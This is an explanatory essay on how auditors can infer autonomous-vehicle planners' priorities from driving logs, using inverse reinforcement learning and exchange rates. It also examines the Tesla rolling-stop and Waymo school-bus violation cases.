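The retrained planner obeyed rules that depend on other people less often, only about 81% of the time at crosswalks and roundabouts. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports a similar weakness in a competition on real Chinese roads, where more than half of the 20 research systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. That figure counts systems that failed in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, so it does not show how often they would fail in ordinary traffic. The researchers suspect that many systems represent a pedestrian or an ambulance only as an object to avoid hitting, with no record of who has priority. Such a system would appear to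 be in a hurry because it would drive in front of a pedestrian whenever it had room.

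## Inferring a planner's priorities from its behaviour

If a robotaxi crosses a solid line to pass a stopped van when it could have waited, that choice is evidence of its planner's priorities. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates those priorities as numerical weights. The analyst assumes that the vehicle was minimising a cost function, then looks for the weights that give its recorded choices the lowest cost among the available options. Control engineers call much the same method inverse optimal control. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces the idea to the control theorist Kalman. Its modern form dates from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000).

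A correct set of weights would let an auditor predict what the car would do on roads it has not yet driven, which a list of past violations does not cover.

### From choices to weights

In the earlier example of the van, each lost second has a weight of 1, and the car passes only if d, the weight on each second over the line, is below 2. Suppose the car passes, then meets another van where waiting would lose it only 5 seconds, and this time it waits. Passing would again have lost 2 seconds and put the car over the line for 4 seconds, so 2 + 4d must be at least 5, which means d is at least 0.75. Together, the two choices show that d is between 0.75 and 2, and encounters with other delays could narrow the range.

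Ng and Russell proved a general version of this, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Each action that the agent could have taken but didn't adds a linear inequality, and the rewards that fit its behaviour are exactly those that satisfy all the inequalities. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.)

Drivers don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so strict inequalities soon contradict each other. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is common in driving research, avoids this by giving lower-cost paths a higher probability instead of assuming that drivers always take the lowest-cost path. A path's probability is proportional to e^(−cost). If d is 1, passing the first van costs 6 and waiting costs 10, so the model gives a 98% chance of passing. The chance falls to 50% if d is 2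 and to 2% if d is 3. The analyst picks the weights that make the whole set of recorded choices most probable.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to human drivers on a motorway. They first chose the features that the cost could depend on, including speed, harsh acceleration and the headways in front and behind. They then cut each recorded drive into five-second stretches and generated up to 33 alternative paths for each stretch by combining 11 target speeds with up to three lanes. A simulation estimated how nearby cars would react to each path. Finally, they repeatedly adjusted the weights, raising a feature's weight in the reward when the real driver had more of it than the model predicted and lowering it when the driver had less.

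Some methods need no list of alternatives. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) estimates the weights in another car's cost function while the car is driving, using its trajectory. Any trajectory that minimises a cost must satisfy a known mathematical condition at each moment, so the method finds the weights for which the observed trajectory comes closest to satisfying it.

### How well fitted weights explain real driving

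Huang and colleagues used 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre section of US Highway 101. They picked 100 vehicles, fitted separate weights to each one and tested them on stretches left out of the fitting. After five seconds, the position predicted with these individual weights was off by 2.07 metres on average. A single set of weights for all drivers was off by 2.68 metres, a standard model of car-following and lane-changing by 4.50 metres, and an assumption of constant speed by 4.99 metres.

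These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. The error is the distance to the closest of the model's three most probable paths, whereas the two simpler models were each scored on a single path. Huang and colleagues also took 50 five-second stretches from drives that lasted 50 to 70 seconds, so the stretches must overlap, and the test set must share many moments with the data used for fitting.

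A closer fit doesn't guarantee better weights. When Huang and colleagues made the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths without reacting, the error fell from 1.57 to 1.53 metres on the fitting data but rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres on the test data.

Their cost function also has no term for the speed limit or any other traffic rule, so its weights can show that a driver likes speed but not how the driver trades speed against obeying the law. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) does include traffic rules among its features. An auditor would need a separate term for each rule of interest.

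The size of a weight can mislead too. In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025), a study of intersections without signals, the four shared weights all started at 1 and stayed close to it, which the researchers attribute to having already scaled the cost terms to similar sizes. The similar weights therefore don't mean that drivers cared equally about each term. The weights for individual drivers were more informative, since drivers with a low weight on safety tended to drive faster.

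*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights to vehicles travelling in pairs, using the same paths that its planner would choose from. Its log-likelihood scores imply that the path the driver took had a typical probability of about 3.5% under the fitted weights, about 2.3% under equal weights and 0.8% under pure chance. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from choosing sensible features rather than from fitting the weights.

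The researchers then changed several weights before using them, because fitting to single moments doesn't reveal problems that build up over a run, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides. A developer's account of learning its weights from human drivers may therefore not describe the weights its cars use.

Fitted weights can still produce driving closer to a human's than weights tuned by experts, as *Driving with Style* (2019) found when it compared the two in a general-purpose driving planner.

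The studies above all fitted weights to human drivers. Reiter, Messerer and colleagues (2022), in *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for Trajectory Prediction of Autonomous Race Cars*, studied automated vehicles in the Roborace competition. They assumed that a rival car trades progress along the track against smooth acceleration, and updated their estimate of its weights as they watched it move. The method ran on a real race car's computer and needed little data, but traffic law does not apply on a racetrack. *ReMAV* (2023) is closer to an audit. It learned a reward from the recorded trajectories of an automated vehicle under test, but used it to find situations where the vehicle was likely to fail, not to measure how the vehicle traded time against rules.

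An auditor investigating one incident may have only one decision to work from. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, fit weights to a single decision, reasoning that a driver's motives can lapse for a moment. They simulate the other actions the driver could have taken, give the highest scores to those with outcomes closest to what happened, and find the weights that best reproduce the scores. They tested whether the method could tell which cars had influenced each other in 115 scenes from German motorways. They couldn't check the weights themselves, because the drivers' true priorities were unknown.

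In simulation, researchers avoid that problem by setting the costs themselves. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) did this for three cars crossing an intersection. The average error in the reconstructed control inputs was 0.02 when the method used the cars' exact decision rules and 0.13 when it used 100 recorded crossings. A smaller sample gave worse results, and a regulator with a few incident files would have much less data than 100 crossings.

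### One speed, several explanations

Suppose a planner chooses a single speed v for a 1,000-metre stretch of road with a speed limit L. It minimises travel time plus a penalty for speeding:

J = 1000/v + w·(v − L)²

The penalty applies only above the limit. At the cheapest speed, the time gained by going slightly faster equals the extra penalty, so 1000/v² = 2w(v − L). Rearranging gives the weight:

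w = 1000 / (2v²(v − L))

If the logged speed is a steady 30 mph (13.41 m/s) in a 25 mph zone (11.18 m/s), w is about 1.24 in metric units. The car saves 14.9 seconds over the kilometre compared with driving at the limit. If the recorded speed is off by up to 1 km/h in either direction, w could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.48.

Now suppose a planner never exceeds the limit in its map, but the map wrongly gives the limit as 30 mph. This planner also drives at 30 and leaves the same record of speed and position. The formula again gives 1.24, even though this planner did not trade compliance with the law for time.

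A test on a road with a 35 mph limit and a correct map would distinguish the two planners. The planner with a weight of 1.24 would drive at about 38 mph, and the one that never speeds would drive at 35. Given the error in the recorded speed, the weight could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.48, but all weights in that range predict speeds between 37.7 and 38.5 mph.

Two other explanations fit the original record. The developer may have deliberately allowed 5 mph over every limit, or a software fault may add 5 mph to every limit the planner reads from its map. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

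| Explanation | 25 mph road, as recorded | 35 mph road, correct map | 25 mph road, re-run with correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades time against speeding, w = 1.24 | 30 mph | 38 mph | 30 mph |
| Never speeds, but map says 30 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph | 25 mph |
| Developer allows 5 mph over the limit | 30 mph | 40 mph | 30 mph |
| Fault adds 5 mph to every limit | 30 mph | 40 mph | 30 mph |

The last two rows, a policy of speeding and a mistake, are the same in every column and would be the same on any other road, so an auditor could never tell them apart from the car's movements alone.

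### Why several sets of weights fit

Ng and Russell recognised that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The most trivial is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all paths equally good. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

That rule could be unfair in an audit. If the only evidence is that the car passed the first van, any weight from 0 up to 2 on crossing the solid line fits. The gap in cost between waiting and passing is widest at 0, so the rule would select 0 and the auditor would report that the planner ignores solid lines, though a weight of 1.9 explains the crossing equally well. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses a safer approach for human drivers, keeping a probability for each possible value of the driver's trade-off and updating the probabilities as more data arrive. An auditor could likewise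 report a range of weights.

More data of the same kind may not narrow the range of weights that could explain a planner's behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. In control engineering, a numerical example in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) starts with known weights and recovers a cost that produces exactly the same controller, although the recovered weights could differ from the true ones. An auditor whose inferred weights perfectly reproduce a vehicle's driving therefore may not have found its real weights.

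Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour. The first is between rewards that always lead to the same choices, such as two rewards that differ only in that every weight is doubled. The second is between rewards that would lead to different choices, but not in the situations observed so far. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments removes all ambiguity of the second kind if the investigator can freely choose the situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing agents that choose with some randomness in sufficiently different environments can reveal their reward.

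Both results depend on knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption and shows that any reward then fits any behaviour. A car that always does 30 in a 25 zone might be maximising a reward that favours speed. It might equally have a reward that penalises speeding and a fault that makes it choose the path with the lowest reward. Observing it on more roads wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the fault could apply everywhere.

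Armstrong and Mindermann show that an investigator can't identify a planner's priorities just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the way the planner uses it yields an explanation about as complex as the reasonable one. Some degenerate explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward and follows a fixed policy, are even simpler. The investigator also needs assumptions from outside the behaviour, for example about which mistakes are plausible.

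That argument is about people, whose decision-making nobody can inspect directly. An automated vehicle's priorities are easier to infer, because engineers wrote the procedure that turns its costs into a path and can test whether that procedure works. A learned policy may have no separate cost and procedure, in which case cost weights fitted to its logs only summarise how it drives.

### What breaks the tie

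Varied situations help most when they change one factor that could explain the car's behaviour at a time. To test whether a car crosses lines to save time, an auditor would compare how it behaves behind vans that cause short and long delays, on similar roads with similar traffic. If every long delay in the data also comes with heavy traffic, the auditor can't tell whether the car is responding to the delay or to the traffic. All the recordings should come from the same software version, since an update can change the planner's weights.

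The auditor also needs to know what map and perception data the planner had at the time. If the log shows a stored limit of 30 mph, the auditor can settle the stale-map case without evidence from a second road. The *Side-by-Side* study scored each path against what the other vehicle actually did next, so that errors in a prediction model wouldn't distort the weights. For an audit, the planner's own recorded predictions are a better input. If the planner predicted that a cyclist would turn off and the cyclist went straight on, scoring its choice against what actually happened would make it look reckless.

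The list of alternative paths is another source of error. Huang and colleagues gave their model up to 33 paths, whereas the research planner that Veer and colleagues describe considers 7,776. If a planner chooses an unlawful path because it never generated a lawful one round an obstacle, the fault is in how it generates paths. An auditor who added the lawful path to the list would wrongly conclude that the planner put a low weight on the law.

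Re-simulation, which means running the driving software again on a recorded scene, can test an explanation directly. Howard and colleagues do something similar for human drivers. They plan a car's action once in the recorded scene and again in a copy where, for example, another car did not overtake. They conclude that the overtaking caused the action if the two plans differ enough. They have to use fitted weights because they can't rerun a person, but an operator can avoid estimating weights by rerunning its actual planner.

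In the speed example, the operator would correct the map and run the scene again. A drop from 30 to 25 mph would confirm that the stale map caused the higher speed. Staying at 30 would rule out the map but leave the other three explanations. A regulator without access to the software could set up comparable situations on a test track, though it would have less control over what the car perceives.

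### Seconds saved per violation

An auditor may not need the true weights. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding a unique reward is often unnecessary, because every plausible candidate may lead to the same answer for a given purpose. To learn whether a car breaks rules to save time, for example, the auditor can measure how much time a violation must save before the car commits it.

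Suppose a fleet meets 250 stopped vans on roads with a solid line. Passing each van requires driving over the line for 4 seconds, and the road is clear each time.

| Time saved by passing | Encounters | Times the car passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50 | 1 |
| 4 s | 50 | 6 |
| 6 s | 50 | 25 |
| 8 s | 50 | 44 |
| 10 s | 50 | 49 |

The car passes in half the cases where passing saves 6 seconds. Its exchange rate is therefore 6 seconds saved for 4 seconds over the line, or 1.5 to 1. The rate stays the same if the developer doubles every weight, and auditors can measure it even when the planner is a learned policy without explicit weights. It's also easier to explain to a court or a legislature than a list of fitted parameters. Crossings rose steadily from 1 to 49 as the time saved grew, which is evidence that the planner trades compliance for time, because a stale map would not produce that pattern.

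Even the true weights can be a poor guide to what a developer wants. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on training driving software with rewards. In at least 13, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty can discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver, which its designers presumably didn't intend. The paper recommends finding where a reward function values two outcomes equally and comparing those points with what people consider acceptable. The exchange rate applies the same idea to recorded driving.

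However, a planner's exchange rate can change from road to road even when its weight stays the same. The planner with a weight of 1.24 saves 14.9 seconds per kilometre by driving 5 mph over a 25 mph limit, or about 3 seconds per mph over the limit. On the 35 mph road, it saves 5.2 seconds per kilometre by driving 3.1 mph over, or about 1.7 seconds per mph. An auditor should therefore report the rate together with the type of road and violation.

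The main reason to want more than a rate is to predict behaviour in new settings. Lazzati and Metelli warn in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that rewards which explain the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a new setting. A regulator can't use a rate measured at stopped vans in one city to predict how the fleet will behave at red lights or in another city's traffic. To decide on expansion, the regulator would need new measurements or tests of the software itself.

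The calculation also assumes that waiting was a safe option and that the planner had correctly detected the line. In the stale map case, dividing the 14.9 seconds by 5 mph gives an exchange rate even though the planner made no such trade. The auditor has to remove such cases first, using the log of the planner's inputs.

We can infer the planner's priorities from the table only because it includes the 125 times the car waited, so a regulator would have to ask the operator for records of those uneventful encounters as well as the violations.

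## Telling convenience from necessity, error and outside instruction

An exchange rate summarises hundreds of encounters, but an inquiry usually starts with one violation and a video of it. Before attributing the violation to convenience, an auditor has to rule out necessity, a perception or map error, and an instruction from a human. The check for error comes first, because a mistake about the speed limit or the position of a stop line makes the other questions pointless.

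### Working through a single violation

The auditor first establishes what the law required at that place and time, and what the car did. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and remain stopped. A car that halts for ten seconds and then drives past while the signals are still showing breaks the law, as does one that never slows down. An auditor who checked only for a one-second halt, as the stop-sign formula does, would miss the first violation.

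The auditor should next check what information the planner had. If its list of objects did not include a red light, the planner can't have traded compliance with the light for time, and the auditor should investigate the perception software instead. Partial detection is harder to classify. Suppose the software estimated a 40% chance that a school bus's stop arm was out, and the car drove on. The developer chose how high that estimate must be before the car stops. A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary stops but more violations, so a perception error can result from a decision about convenience.

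The auditor then looks for instructions from police or remote assistance. An instruction that arrived after the car began to move can't explain why it started moving. The auditor also needs to know what the remote assistant could see and what question the software had sent.

The auditor checks whether a safe, lawful alternative existed by working back to the last moment when the car could have complied safely. For the car that sped towards a blind junction, that moment came before the swerve. A stationary car could have stayed where it was if nothing was about to hit it.

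A violation that passes all these checks could still be a one-off software fault, so as a last step the auditor looks for a pattern across similar encounters.

American investigators have used parts of this procedure. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. The agency's questions to Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), cover nearly every step.

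| Step | What NHTSA asked Waymo to provide |
|---|---|
| Rule and conduct | Video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until at least 30 seconds after it; whether Waymo believes its approach complies with each school-bus law |
| Perception | How the software detects stopped school buses; video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements |
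| Outside instruction | When the car asked for remote assistance, video of the assistance, and the criteria for letting a car proceed |
| Lawful alternative | When, if ever, a car may pass a stopped school bus; a brief explanation of the decision behind each violation |
| Pattern | How often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus; software version and number of passengers in each incident; design changes and the reasons for them |

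Little of what investigators learned is public. The public copy of Waymo's reply to a separate NHTSA inquiry leaves the answers about individual incidents blank. The clearest published account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which reconstructs one incident from video and includes the car's exchange with remote assistance. NHTSA has also compared the dates of incidents with the date of a software fix. Neither agency has published a comparison of violation rates by delay, traffic behind the car or passengers aboard, so those tests remain proposals.

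### Looking for a pattern

A pattern test varies something that affects convenience while keeping the hazards similar, as the stopped-van table did for delay. This is harder with traffic behind the car, because a car that rolls through more stop signs when someone is close behind might be avoiding either delay to that driver or a rear-end collision. The auditor can separate the two by looking at cars that have already stopped with a stationary queue behind them. The risk from behind is then small, so a car that pulls out unlawfully is more likely to be responding to the queue's delay.

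If violations are more common with passengers aboard, the planner may be breaking rules to save them time or spare them harsh braking. But occupied cars also drive at different hours and in different places from empty ones, so the auditor should compare violation rates at the same junctions and times of day. If the rates are the same, the planner could still be breaking rules to save time, because its cost function may penalise lost time on every trip, including the drive to pick someone up.

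Comparing software versions is the easiest of these tests. Suppose a fleet rolls through 4 of 40,000 required stops on an old version, then 20 of 40,000 on a new version at the same junctions. If the update had changed nothing, each of the 24 violations would have been equally likely to occur under either version, and the chance of 20 or more occurring under the new one would be about 1 in 1,300. The update therefore probably raised the rate, but the auditor needs the design records to learn whether it changed the planner's priorities or introduced a fault.

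An auditor who tries twenty such comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look significant by chance. Writing down the comparison before opening the data avoids much of this problem.

### How many stops an auditor has to see

Rare violations take a lot of driving to find. If a car rolls through one stop in 10,000, each stop has a 0.9999 chance of being lawful, and the chance that n independent stops are all lawful is 0.9999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is 29,956, so an auditor needs about 30,000 independent stops for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

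The number of stops an auditor must check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation is roughly 3 divided by the violation rate. Conversely, an auditor who sees 30,000 lawful stops and no violations can only say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

A camera at a junction where a robotaxi stops every ten minutes, twelve hours a day, would take almost 14 months to record 30,000 stops. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that Waymo drove about two million miles a week. Assuming one stop sign per mile, the operator would record 30,000 stops across its fleet in about two and a half hours.

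Those stops may not be independent, though. If a tree hides the sign at one junction, the vehicle may make the same error on every visit there, and even a thousand visits to other junctions won't reveal it. The sample has to cover many junctions, hours and weather conditions.

Comparing two rates takes still more data. An auditor needs about 235,000 stops in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1 violation in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 at the 5% significance level. With rates of 2% and 4%, about 1,100 stops in each group are enough. Pattern tests are therefore practical for common violations, but for rare ones they need close to a whole fleet's records.

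A tolerance that a developer programmed should produce a violation whenever its conditions hold, so reproducing those conditions is a more efficient way to find it than random sampling. If a car rolls through half the stops that meet the conditions, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing at least one violation in five tries.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla introduced a function called "rolling stop" in an early-access version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software, which is driver assistance despite the name. Tesla described the function when it recalled 53,822 cars to remove it, in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it met seven conditions:

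- The driver had enabled the function through the profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop.

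These conditions rule out most other explanations. The function worked only where the software had recognised an all-way stop, so a missed sign can't explain the failure to stop. It worked only when the software detected no relevant traffic, so the car wasn't avoiding a hazard. The car could also have stopped, as it did whenever a condition failed. Tesla wrote that it had "designed" the function to let the car through without stopping. The design document is therefore enough to show, without any statistics, that the car broke the rule for convenience.

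The driver's choice of profile is the closest thing to an outside instruction. Motor Authority reports that Tesla's rolling-stop function worked only in the "Assertive" profile, and that drivers could also choose "Chill" or "Average". The driver was still legally responsible for the car, but Tesla decided how it would behave at stop signs in the "Assertive" profile.

Claims Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view. Musk was arguing that the violation was harmless, not that it was necessary. The function also allowed speeds almost three times as high as the one he cited. Tesla said it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the function.

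How NHTSA learned of the function is less clear. Tesla's chronology goes from the 2020 release to meetings with the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022, and gives no reason for them. Tesla decided on the recall on 20 January. The Drive reports that several Twitter users had contacted NHTSA beforehand, while the agency said only that it regularly discusses such systems with manufacturers. Public complaints could plausibly have prompted the meetings, but the function had been in use for nearly 15 months by the first one.

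In February 2023, after disabling the rolling-stop function, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta for behaviour that included incomplete stops at intersections and failures to follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). An auditor could not assume that the same design choice explained the new violations, because a missed sign or another part of the planner could produce the same speed trace. NHTSA has since opened a broader investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's system.

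Tesla's later speed profiles, including one named "Mad Max", also let the driver choose how to trade speed against caution. An auditor could test them by driving the same roads in similar traffic with each profile. An incorrect speed limit in the map would affect every profile, so it wouldn't explain why one drove faster than another. Even with a record of the active profile, the auditor has to separate the driver's choice of profile from Tesla's choice of how far each profile may exceed the limit.

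### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo began with a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A robotaxi without a safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. At the time, NHTSA had counted only that media report and none from the manufacturer. The agency judged that earlier incidents were likely, given how many miles the fleet drove.

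Cameras mounted on school buses in Austin exposed the violations, according to Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The school district counted 19 violations by 20 November 2025, an average of 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The cameras photograph vehicles that fail to stop, so the district could count violations but not calculate how often a Waymo that met a bus went past it.

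Waymo's December recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the company's explanation for why its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on, which looks like impatience on video. The software included features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles such as public and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

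The filing covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo said that after the update, the software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out.

If this account is right, the cause was a prediction error combined with a bad ranking of rules. The car could have safely and lawfully stayed where it was, but it broke the law to let another vehicle make progress. That vehicle was a bus loading children, and it didn't need the road cleared. The individual violations are better described as errors, but the ranking was still a design choice. According to Waymo, the ranking had caused no such behaviour until the prediction software changed.

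An auditor can also test Waymo's account. If it is right, the violations should begin with the new release, end with the fix and be most common where the car seemed to block a bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, which fits the expected start. Other evidence fits less well. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that starts before the release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, although Austin had documented 19 violations by the following week. Part of that difference may come from counting citations in one case and documented violations in the other.

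The violations after 17 November, when Waymo finished installing the fix, pose the biggest difficulty. Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Either the fix didn't fully work or the later violations had other causes. NHTSA has not yet made a finding.

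An exchange with remote assistance explains at least one case of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody was hit.

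Convenience is a poor explanation for the car's move, because the car had no passenger, had already waited, and moved because a human gave it a wrong answer. The design of the exchange still deserves scrutiny, since that one answer was enough to send a stationary car past a school bus. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that, at darkened traffic signals, its cars wait for remote assistance to answer such requests before they proceed, but waiting only helps if the answer is reliable.

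Without the message to Michigan, the log of position and speed would show only that the car stopped, waited and drove past a bus. The fault described in Waymo's recall filing could produce the same trace, and so could a planner whose penalty for delay had come to exceed its penalty for passing.

Perception may have contributed to other incidents. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. But the district said that in a violation on 1 December, the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). A late change in the signals therefore can't explain that violation.

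The early counts don't settle whether the fix helped. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a school week, there was only a 5% chance of two school weeks without one, so a fix that ended the violations should have been noticeable quickly. Instead, the district's total rose by five in about eight weeks. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced about 7.5 violations, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

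Waymo later said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the old rate, twenty school weeks would have brought about 30 violations in Austin alone, so no citations over that period would be good evidence of improvement if buses and police still caught violations as reliably as before. Outsiders can't check the trend against NHTSA's data because the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

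### When a company keeps running with a known fault

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those five cars may have been running the old version. Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked by email whether Waymo had stopped or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to halt service during those hours (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*).

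The best argument for treating this as a choice is that Waymo's managers had information that no individual car had. They knew their cars were passing school buses, and the district had offered them a lawful alternative that would have meant about eight fewer hours of service a day. Each car may have made a mistake, but the company kept the cars on the road knowing that more violations were likely. It also weighed the issue explicitly. Before deciding on a recall, its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses.

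The best counterargument is that knowing about an error rate is not the same as choosing the errors. Every fleet has known faults. If driving on with any of them made the resulting violations deliberate, almost no violation would count as an error, and the distinction would be useless to a regulator. Waymo approved a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet within three weeks, which suggests it didn't want the violations to continue. If later incidents came from a remote agent's mistake or an unfamiliar light pattern, Waymo may not have known about those causes when it refused to stop.

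A halt might not have made children safer either, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But that total covers every driver in the city, while Waymo's two dozen violations came from its cars alone in about five months. A fair comparison needs the number of buses each group met, which NHTSA asked Waymo to supply. Even a favourable result would not make the violations lawful, and ABC News's Good Morning America quotes a Waymo manager as acknowledging that "just operating safely isn't enough".

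The objection that every fleet has known faults is stronger, but it applies best to faults that a company can't easily avoid. Waymo could have considered narrower measures than an eight-hour halt, such as keeping cars off streets with scheduled bus stops at pick-up time, or requiring two remote agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. A company that rejects such measures only because they would slow the service is choosing convenience from the day it could have adopted them. But if its reason is that they would create a greater danger, such as cars stranded in traffic, that is a safety reason a regulator can test.

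An auditor should therefore judge the car's reason for each violation separately from the company's reason for continuing to operate. In Austin, the published evidence suggests that software error and a mistaken human instruction caused the cars' violations. Waymo deliberately kept operating from at least late November 2025. Whether it did so for convenience depends on how it compared the risks of stopping and continuing, and it has not published that comparison.

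## What the planner's internal records say about its reasons

In Austin, one stored question to a remote assistant and its one-word answer explained a violation that the car's movements alone could not. An operator log can hold many more records of this kind:

- the objects the software detected, with their type, position, speed and the software's confidence in each
- the paths it predicted for other road users
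- the candidate paths it considered for itself, and the cost terms for each
- the action it planned and the action the car carried out
- the versions of the software and map
- messages to and from remote assistance.

Mandated recorders do not have to store most of the planner's internal data, so the operator decides what to save. One operator may store every cost term, while another stores only the chosen path.

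### Reading a modular planner's log

A modular system has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and a log can record the data they exchange. The table shows an invented log entry for the moment a car reaches a stopped van beside a solid line. Each number is a weighted penalty. The weights are 1.0 for each second lost and 1.2 for each second over the line.

| Candidate path | Time | Comfort | Clearance | Solid line | Total |
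|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Cross the line for 4 seconds (chosen) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 4.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Crossing the line adds a penalty of 4.8 but reduces the penalty for lost time by 8.0. Without the time term, the total penalty would be 0.5 for waiting and 5.6 for crossing, so the car would have waited. The entry also shows that the planner had registered the line, because it applied a penalty for crossing it, and that its list of options included a lawful one with no clearance penalty. An auditor who had only the car's movements would need dozens of similar encounters to reach the same conclusion.

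A planner's scores may not show all of its preferences, because many planners discard some paths before scoring the rest. If a filter removed every path that kept the car stationary for more than eight seconds, the table of scores would include no waits that long, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the car had no lawful option. The auditor therefore needs the filter's rules and a list of the paths it removed.

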